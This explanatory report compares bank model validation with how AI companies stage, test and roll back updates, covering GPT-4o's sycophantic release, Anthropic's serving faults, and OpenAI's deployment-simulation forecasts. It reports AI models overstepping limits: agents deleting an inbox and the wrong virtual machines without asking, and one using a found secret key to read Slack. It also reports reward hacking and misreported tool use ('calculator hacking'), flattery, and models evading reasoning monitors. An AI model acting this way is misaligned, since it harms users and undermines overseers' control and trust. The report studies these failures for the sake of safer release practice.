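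In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but it does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. Supervisors have been asking banks directly instead. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported in October that three American regulators were questioning banks about advanced models, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems.

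The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4 with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title is the US government's current term for AI in general. The framework bases scrutiny on the consequences of a failure rather than on how advanced the technology is (OCC, 2026). A simple agent that can make payments could therefore need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. More consequential uses may also need more independent validation. However, the framework sets no new requirements for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It also lets banks adapt the frequency and independence of their checks to systems that change continuously or give different answers to the same question.

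Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has taken a broader approach. Its AI risk guidelines, finalized on October 7, 2026, cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies, with controls in proportion to the risk. They take effect a year later, and institutions may introduce them in phases, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agentic AI needs further guidance, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

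Under the Singapore guidelines, banks are also accountable for AI that other companies develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Suppliers' updates therefore matter to the bank. For example, the developer of a frontier model used in a bank's customer service may change the model on its own schedule. The bank's validators can compare the old and new versions on the bank's own cases only if they know about the change and the developer keeps both versions available long enough to test.

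## How AI companies release updates in stages, and which bad updates got through

AI companies release updates in stages and keep the old version in case they need it. But they have much less time than banks to see the consequences of each update, and several bad ones have got through. A bank may need two years to find out whether a challenger's borrowers repay. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in less than a year, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

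### OpenAI's release sequence in 2025

OpenAI described its steps on May 2, 2025, while explaining an update that it had just withdrawn. Its engineers often test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them into one candidate. The candidate goes through four kinds of check:

1. In offline evaluations, engineers run it on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, everyday chat and other subjects.
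2. Experts on the staff spend time talking to it, looking for problems the fixed questions might miss. OpenAI calls these "vibe checks".
3. Safety evaluations measure whether it would help malicious users do harm, and how it answers high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide.
4. A small number of users get it in an A/B test. OpenAI compares how often people click thumbs up or thumbs down, which of two answers they prefer, and how they use the product.

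If the results look good, the company rolls out the update to everyone. When a model may be more capable than any before it, the company also tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and people inside and outside the company try to make it misbehave, which is called red teaming.

As in a bank, the live split comes after the checks that don't expose customers to the new model. But the sequence had two weaknesses. Tests for deception and for hallucination (stating false things as fact) were mostly used to track progress and didn't directly block a launch. There was also no fixed rule for what to do when the checks disagreed, as happened in April 2025.

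### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The faulty update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it encouraged their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The cause was probably a combination of changes to the training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

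Training can start to favour flattery when thumbs-up clicks count for more of the reward. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on expected thumbs-up clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks count for 10 percent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.63. If they count for 30 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.68.

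The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, however, felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it, although OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, also explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI went with the evaluation and A/B test results over the testers' concerns and launched the update.

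The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI watched the early results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, April 28, they began returning all traffic to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

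About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback. The update went from a small test to all of them in about a day, and was fully deployed for about two days before the first fix.

The system prompt may also have been part of the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on its behaviour. This would help explain why changing the prompt worked so quickly, although OpenAI mostly blamed training in its longer account.

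### How the challenger won

The A/B test failed because it measured success in nearly the same way as the new reward. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up clicks, then took users' approval as evidence that the model was better. A flattering model would do well on both measures, so testing it on more users would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Early results from higher credit limits can mislead a bank in the same way, but the bank eventually sees who defaults. If ChatGPT encourages someone to quit a job or stop speaking to a relative, OpenAI may never learn how it turned out.

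In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This helps only if people tire of flattery after a few weeks, so the company also needs a measure that doesn't depend on whether users are pleased.

A guardrail metric could have provided one. For example, testers could write 1,000 conversations in which the user is plainly mistaken and count how often each version agrees with the user. If the old version agrees in 10 percent of them and the new one in 18 percent, the update fails a guardrail that allows an increase of at most two percentage points, regardless of how many thumbs-up clicks it gets.

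The expert testers had the competence that bank supervisors look for in a validator, but not enough influence. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be harmless, which makes it hard to judge the company fairly in hindsight. If these false alarms are common, stopping for every one would block many good updates. Even so, a vague worry would justify a few days of targeted tests to find its cause.

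### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looked good. It also promised to:

- give more weight to hands-on testing, and add a test for sycophancy
- improve its evaluations and A/B tests
- sometimes let volunteers try an update before launch, in what it called an "alpha" phase
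- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The clearest evidence that OpenAI kept the first promise is that it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and the other whether it accurately reported its actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

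GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less prone to "laziness", or giving up on a task too soon, according to Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. But it sometimes pushed ahead without asking permission, or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and continuing when a task gets difficult. Guardrails are meant to block a challenger that improves on one measure but gets worse on others, and OpenAI rejected this one for that reason.

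This decision was easier than the one in April 2025 because the tests showed a problem. OpenAI also promised to stop a launch when the numbers look good and only the testers object, but the GPT-6.1 Astra case doesn't show whether it would keep that promise.

There is some progress on the other promises. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, lists a weakness as well as improvements. Misbehaviour had become harder to detect by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI released it anyway because it was less likely than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety restrictions. The company evidently accepts some regressions and not others, but the overview, which summarises a longer document, doesn't give the margins it uses to decide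 or mention sycophancy.

That longer document, called a system card, shows that companies can also make mistakes in their tests. On September 22, 19 days after the launch, OpenAI (2026) corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation.

### How companies release models now

By September 2026, OpenAI was starting its checks earlier and continuing them for longer. A model like GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as intended, before OpenAI's staff could use it. OpenAI also compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

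OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. The model could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance, so OpenAI planned to give access for advanced security work to a small group of alpha testers first and to more defenders later. This restriction was meant to limit misuse, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI now uses volunteers to check a model's personality. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that the ordinary version also went out in stages, first to a limited set of organisations and within days to paying ChatGPT users.

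Anthropic, which makes Claude, described its usual checks in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). It runs benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), safety evaluations and speed tests. Engineers then try the new version themselves and release it to small "canary" groups before releasing it more widely. Anthropic also restricts access to some models. In September 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public but kept Mythos 5.1 for selected organisations, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Google has often released its Gemini models first as "preview" versions, which developers can try before Google declares them ready for general use.

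These checks mostly concern new models, but several of the worst declines in Claude's answers came from changes to the surrounding software while the model's weights stayed the same.

### The Claude faults of August and September 2025

On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's systems began mistakenly sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could handle much longer texts. At first the error affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread traffic between servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of requests.

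About 30 percent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A low error rate can affect many users because each person sends many requests. If 0.8 percent of requests go wrong at random, someone who sends 45 has about a 30 percent chance of getting at least one bad answer. These errors were not spread evenly, because the system tended to send a user's next message to the same server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

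Two more faults appeared in late August. In one, an incorrect setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (the pieces of text a model produces one at a time) that should have been very unlikely. An English answer might suddenly contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious error.

The third fault was in how the server chooses tokens. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks from the most likely ones. In December 2024, engineers found that the most likely token sometimes disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, depending on details such as how many requests the server was handling together,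 so the same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed these faults. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its scores hardly fell. The evaluations were noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users on different platforms reported different symptoms, which made the complaints look random. When complaints jumped on August 29, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic.

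The formula used earlier for loan tests shows how hard a small fault is to detect. Suppose Claude normally completes 80 percent of tasks, but only 40 percent on the wrong server. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong server, its success rate falls to 79.7 percent, and detecting that difference would take about 247,000 tasks for each version. If 16 percent go to the wrong server, the rate falls to 73.6 percent, and about 680 tasks for each version would be enough. A benchmark can detect a routing error only if its questions go through the same routing system as users' requests.

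Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, but the fix didn't reach all of the company's own services until September 16, and was still rolling out to Amazon's cloud service after that. On September 2, the company rolled back the change that caused the stray characters, and between September 4 and 12 it rolled back the one that caused the missing tokens. It then replaced the shortcut with a slightly less efficient but exact calculation. It also added a test for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive evaluations, and promised to run quality checks continuously on the live service.

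### The Claude Code decline of March and April 2026

About six months later, users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, each meant to make the product faster or its answers shorter.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how long Claude thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, the medium setting gave slightly worse results but was much faster. Users soon said Claude seemed less intelligent. Users could switch back to high, and Anthropic made the option easier to find, but most kept the default. The company restored high as the default on April 7.

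Anthropic's tests had shown a small regression, but the company misjudged whether users would accept it in return for speed. It could have compared the two settings on a random share of users and decided beforehand how much quality it was willing to give up.

The next change, on March 26, affected people who returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete its old reasoning once, to save them money and time, but a bug made it keep deleting its reasoning at every later step. Claude kept working but lost track of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug probably also made people reach their usage limits sooner.

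The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, so a short test would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and they fixed it on April 10.

On April 16, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 words in its final answer. The company had tested this for several weeks without finding a regression. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

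Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use exactly the same version as the public. It also promised gradual rollouts and soak periods for changes that might make Claude less capable. During a soak period, a new version runs for a set time before it goes any further, which gives slow faults time to appear, including those that appear only after an hour's break. Anthropic had already described canary groups as normal practice in 2025, so the promise of gradual rollouts suggests that changes to prompts and settings hadn't always gone through them.

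### Testing the whole served system

The table lists the six faults at Anthropic. None of them changed a model's weights.

| Fault | Period | Published size of the effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 to September 16, 2025, and later on Amazon's service | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% | Corrected routing |
| Stray characters in answers | August 25 to September 2, 2025 | A small subset of users | Rollback |
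| Most likely token sometimes missing | Late August to September 12, 2025 | No figure | Rollback, then an exact calculation |
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Slightly worse results in internal tests | Old setting restored |
| Reasoning deleted at every step | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Sessions idle for over an hour | Bug fix |
| Limits on answer length | April 16 to 20, 2026 | 3% drop on one evaluation | Instruction removed |

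A company that tests only the model will miss faults like these. It needs to test everything that affects the answer, including the prompt, the settings, the stored conversation, the routing and the chips. Its test questions should take the same path through the system as users' questions. A bank faces the same problem when its live system prepares inputs differently from its development system, and a shadow run can reveal the difference.

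A sensible-looking prompt change can make a model much worse at a task. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested two small open models on three kinds of task. Adding general rules to the user's prompt lowered one model's score from 26 out of 30 to 9 on a task that involved answering from supplied documents and citing them properly. Stricter instructions about output format improved both models' results on data extraction. Thirty cases are too few to show how often this happens in real products, but they show that a prompt can help with one task and hurt another.

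No company can test every combination. Three types of chip, five models, four effort settings and two products would make 120 combinations, before counting different prompts. Engineers can test the most common combinations thoroughly and a random sample of the rest. They can also avoid making several changes at once, or randomly assign users to each change separately. If a random half of Claude Code's users had got the lower effort setting, and a separately chosen random half had got the new caching, complaints would have been more common in the groups that got the faulty changes. Anthropic instead had to identify three separate problems from complaints that were all mixed together.

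### Releasing in steps

In a gradual rollout, a company gives the new version to perhaps 1 percent of users, then 5, 25 and 100 percent. It checks the results before each step and rolls the update back if something goes wrong. As in a bank's live split, a hash of each user's account number keeps that user on the same version from day to day.

For a product as large as ChatGPT, with 500 million users, even a first step of 1 percent reaches 5 million people. If an update seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week, that step would harm about 50 people, compared with 5,000 after a full release. A first step of 50,000 users would be safer, but the company would have a 61 percent chance of seeing no cases in a week. Even if it saw none, the true rate could still be as high as six in 100,000, or 30,000 people a week after a full release. These figures assume that the company notices every case,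 but it won't notice every case of harm from bad personal advice.

The length of each step therefore matters as much as its size. Crashes show up within minutes, but a change in personality may become clear only after days of complaints. OpenAI saw the problem with GPT-4o about two days after the update had reached all users, and expanding it from the first users to everyone had taken less time than that.

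Companies can also start with volunteers or selected customers, who may expect faults and often explain what feels wrong in more detail than users in an A/B test. But they aren't a fair sample. Programmers who sign up for early access, for example, are unlikely to ask about a divorce. An A/B test on random users therefore gives a better comparison.

Developers who build products on a model can often request a fixed version, identified by a date or number, and switch to a new one after testing it. This gives a bank's validators time to compare the two. But usually only the weights are fixed. The 2025 faults affected developers using Claude directly, even though the models' names hadn't changed. The March and April 2026 faults didn't affect these developers, because the changes were in Anthropic's own products.

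Automatic triggers can stop a rollout faster than people can. A company might automatically return to the old version if errors double, answers take twice as long, or Thai characters appear in replies to English questions. Such triggers work best for faults that a computer can count. OpenAI has also added automatic checks on single actions for the GPT-6 Astra models, using separate software that monitors the model's reasoning and actions and stops activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then get a chance to review the action before the model continues. OpenAI warns that these checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

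### Retrain, wait or roll back

*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) gives a set of rules for deciding what to do once a company suspects a fault. The paper studies small prediction models that, like scorecards, become less accurate as the world changes.

Their system retrains a model only if a detector has found a change, at least 70 percent of the recent cases needed for training have known outcomes, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If the detector has found a change but another condition fails, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model running.

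A retrained model first handles 20 percent of cases, until 300 of them have known outcomes. It then handles all cases until another 600 have known outcomes, while the old model runs in shadow. The system rolls back to the old model if the new one is less accurate by more than a set margin, if it does worse than always guessing the most common answer, or if the incoming data look corrupted.

To be promoted, the new model must also do better than the old one on the cases where only one of them is right. If the new model alone is right in *a* cases and the old one alone in *b*, (*a* − *b*)/√(*a* + *b*) must be at least 1. A new model that wins 60 of these cases and loses 45 scores 1.46 and stays, but if it wins 55 and loses 50, it scores 0.49 and the system restores the old model. This standard is loose, since an equally good model would pass about one time in six.

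How soon the system can retrain after a rollback depends on the cause. If the data were corrupted, it can't retrain until 200 cases in a row are clean or a long waiting period ends. If the new model was simply worse, the wait is shorter, and a severe fall in accuracy can end it early.

The researchers tested the system on 13 series of data, including electricity prices, flight delays and insect sensor readings. They scored each approach by its correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When each retraining lowered the score by no more than one wrong prediction did, the best results came from two simpler approaches, retraining on a schedule and retraining whenever the detector found a change. Removing the trial stage, and with it the possibility of rollback, improved the full system's results on 11 of the 13 series. The trials had delayed or rejected many new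 models that would have helped.

The full system did better when retraining carried a larger penalty. On four series, it beat both simple approaches and never retraining once the penalty for each retraining reached the equivalent of 41 to 237 errors, depending on the series. Above roughly 1,000 to 2,000 errors, never retraining was better. In the main test with subtly corrupted data, the system rolled back models but still scored about 8 percent lower than retraining at every alarm. Matching the wait to the cause raised accuracy from 62 to 67 percent in a later test, but the researchers had designed that test to create the situation where it would help.

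AI companies may still have good reason to roll out updates gradually despite these results. In the study, every error counted equally and the old model was often getting worse, so any delay in replacing it led to more errors. The previous version of GPT-4o was working acceptably, and a few more weeks of it would have done little harm. One answer that encourages a dangerous decision can also matter more than thousands of slightly better ones. But Sadeghian and colleagues show that caution has a downside, which companies should weigh against the harm it prevents.

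Suppose a good update is worth $1 million a day to users, and a bad one costs them $20 million a day. The company could hold each update at 5 percent of users for a week, long enough to reveal a fault. If one update in ten is bad, delaying the good ones costs an average of about $6 million per update. Without the hold, a bad update would reach everyone and take five days to notice and reverse. The hold would save $95 million per bad update, or $9.5 million per update on average, which is more than the delay costs. If only one update in twenty is bad, the average saving falls to about $4.8 million per update, which is less than the delay costs.

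Companies often combine responses to a bad update. OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's system prompt, because that was quick, and then rolled back the whole model. Anthropic repaired its routing and caching faults but dealt with others by rolling back changes. It also rolled back the suspect code for Sonnet 4, although it couldn't reproduce the fault there. The advantage of a rollback is that engineers can remove a fault without understanding it, but they have to know which change to reverse, which is difficult when several changes overlap.

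### What a rollback cannot undo

As in a bank, a rollback affects only later results and doesn't undo earlier harm. If someone quit a job on GPT-4o's advice in April 2025, restoring the old version didn't give them the job back. Programmers who had used faulty code from Claude still had to find and fix it. After the 2026 decline, Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers, which made up for some of the lost use but didn't compensate them for lost work.

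A bad version can also affect conversations after the company replaces it. If a user continues an old chat, the restored model's input includes the earlier flattering replies, so it may continue in the same tone. Users' clicks on the bad version's replies could also end up in the training data for the next version, unless the company removes them.

A bad update can do more harm when the model can act by itself. Pearl mentions an AI agent that deleted a researcher's entire inbox without permission, and restoring an older model doesn't restore lost emails. For actions like deleting files or sending payments, the safeguard has to work before the action, for example by asking the user to confirm or keeping a copy of the files.

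## Replaying past conversations through a candidate model

An AI company can run a replay much like a bank's. It has a candidate model answer the messages from past conversations and checks the replies for misbehaviour before any user uses the new version. The company can judge each new reply immediately, whereas a bank's replay can't show whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. However, the company still can't see what the user would have done next.

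OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and compare its forecasts with how the models behaved after release. They wanted to address three weaknesses of ordinary safety tests. Test writers can cover only the problems they think of. They often choose difficult or hostile prompts, which show how a model behaves under pressure but not how often it misbehaves in everyday use. The model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

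### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI wants to replace model A, the champion, with model B, the challenger.

1. Software removes account details and other identifying information from recent conversations with A. Staff then draw a random sample of user messages. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete A's reply and everything after it.
2. B writes a new reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
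3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Staff write grading instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour, including any the audit found, and then stop changing them. Another AI model applies the instructions to every reply. If it flags 20 replies in 100,000, the forecast for B is 20 per 100,000.
5. If OpenAI releases B, the same grader applies the same instructions to B's real conversations.

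Staff can then check whether the audit missed a new kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the direction they predicted, and how close the forecasts were. A score on deliberately hard questions can't be checked this way, because it doesn't predict how often users will see a problem.

### The test on four GPT-5 models

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader, to check for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

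For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts publicly on March 6, 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 they registered new forecasts, one day before they looked at the real results, so they couldn't fit the forecasts to those results. However, OpenAI didn't have the April forecasts when it launched the model.

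The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One was OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave and covers only disallowed content. The other was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

### What the 92 percent means

Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92 percent), compared with 7 (54 percent) for Challenging Prompts. The simulation's one mistake was to predict a fall in sexual content between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, when the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation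 correctly predicted the direction of 84 percent of the large changes.

The gap between the two methods depends on very few cases. Three of the six mistakes by Challenging Prompts concern extremist content. No model failed any of those test conversations, so the scores were tied and did not predict a direction. Without these three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times. On the 14 smaller changes in disallowed content, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

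Before a release, a company can see which rates the simulation predicts will change by a factor of 1.5, but not which ones actually will. Going by the rounded figures that Williams and colleagues published for disallowed content, the simulation predicted 12 changes of about that size, and 10 went in the predicted direction. That is still a good result, and it is a better guide to how far a company could trust a warning before launch.

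### What a 1.5-fold error means for a rate

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts missed the real rates by a median factor of 1.5, so half of them were off by at least that much. Suppose the current model writes 25 harassing replies in every 100,000, and the forecast for the candidate is 20. If the forecast is off by a factor of 1.5, the candidate's real rate is either 30 or about 13. The company couldn't tell whether the candidate would write harassing replies more often than the current model or about half as often.

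Forecasts with this much error are too rough for a guardrail metric with a narrow margin, but they can show that a rate has tripled. The table gives six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
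| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The results didn't support the researchers' main registered hypothesis, that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than GPT-5.2's rates did. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better, and both methods had a median error of about 1.5. For many kinds of misbehaviour, the two models had similar rates, so assuming no change was often a good guess. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed by less. This pattern is encouraging because a company runs a replay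 mainly to find large changes, but the researchers hadn't registered it as a test.

The simulation also forecast disallowed content better than Challenging Prompts did in 6 of 9 categories. It had been ahead in 8 before the researchers corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates, which they found after seeing the results. They no longer count this comparison as confirmation, although its average result would narrowly pass the usual 5 percent significance test.

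### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score highly in training without doing what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking was the only important new kind of misbehaviour the researchers know of in ChatGPT conversations with these models. The automated audit found it when they later simulated GPT-5.1's release using GPT-5's conversations.

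A test of fixed questions would have missed calculator hacking unless someone had thought to look for it. The replayed conversations contained no examples of it, because GPT-5 didn't do it, but they gave GPT-5.1 ordinary occasions to do it. However, calculator hacking was easy for the audit to find because it was fairly common, and one success doesn't show how many rarer behaviors the audit would miss.

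The worst forecast was also for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted that it would almost disappear in GPT-5.4, at 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about three times that of GPT-5.2. If OpenAI had used this forecast as a guardrail, GPT-5.4 would have passed easily.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining gap had to come from the simulated conditions or from chance. To measure the effect of using old conversations, they separately compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own users with its replies to GPT-5.2's users. The simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors. If they had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was generating the replies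 with different software from the live product's, which is the same kind of problem as a bank's training-serving skew. They have since fixed it.

Comparing two simulations removes some of this error. GPT-5.2's simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, about a third below its real rate of 56.0, and the shortfall for GPT-5.4 was even larger. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate of 36.5 with GPT-5.2's real rate would suggest a large fall. Comparing the two simulated rates suggests almost no change, which is closer to the slight rise that occurred.

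OpenAI now reports its forecasts this way. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), staff simulated GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on the same kind of conversations. They expected disallowed sexual content to rise by 40 percent, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies, and poor answers about mental health to fall by about as much. OpenAI judged the rise acceptable because the rate was still low. Its significance test allowed a 10 percent risk of a false alarm for each kind of misbehaviour and did not correct for testing many kinds. With 20 kinds, up to about two would look significant by chance.

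The simulation seems to have improved. When staff replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. But they had changed the method too much to fairly check their earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against its real rates. Each change this large may improve the next forecast, but it also prevents a fair check of the last one.

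### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can take actions. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in one session, and these depend on files and services that have since changed. If staff let an unreleased model repeat the session on live systems, it could delete real data or leak a password.

OpenAI therefore has another model write the responses that the tools would have given. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator four sources of information:

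- the record of the original session, so that the same command gets the same result, including temporary failures, which often lead a model to misbehave
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where many commands can really run
- a database of past commands and the responses they received
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model a session's real and simulated endings in random order and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated ending as real 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of the four sources, and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers had adjusted the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. In later simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, a newer judge model picked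 the simulated ending 42 to 43 percent of the time.

Realistic sessions are useful only if they lead to correct forecasts. The best evidence so far that they do comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation predicted that the model would take more actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, and OpenAI saw a rise of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of the model. However, some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of Sol, which made the forecast easier.

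In one real session, a user allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later wrote that some unsaved work might be lost. OpenAI released Sol because such actions were rare, and advised people to supervise it on long coding tasks.

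By contrast, serious flags fell when OpenAI replayed staff coding tasks through GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol on the same tasks. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. However, Astra searched for passwords and access keys more often than Sol did. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. It took a secret key from a running service's settings and, without asking for permission, used the key to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system.

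### Whether the model knows it's a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave well only for that reason. Realistic inputs make recognition less likely, because ordinary user messages contain few signs of a test.

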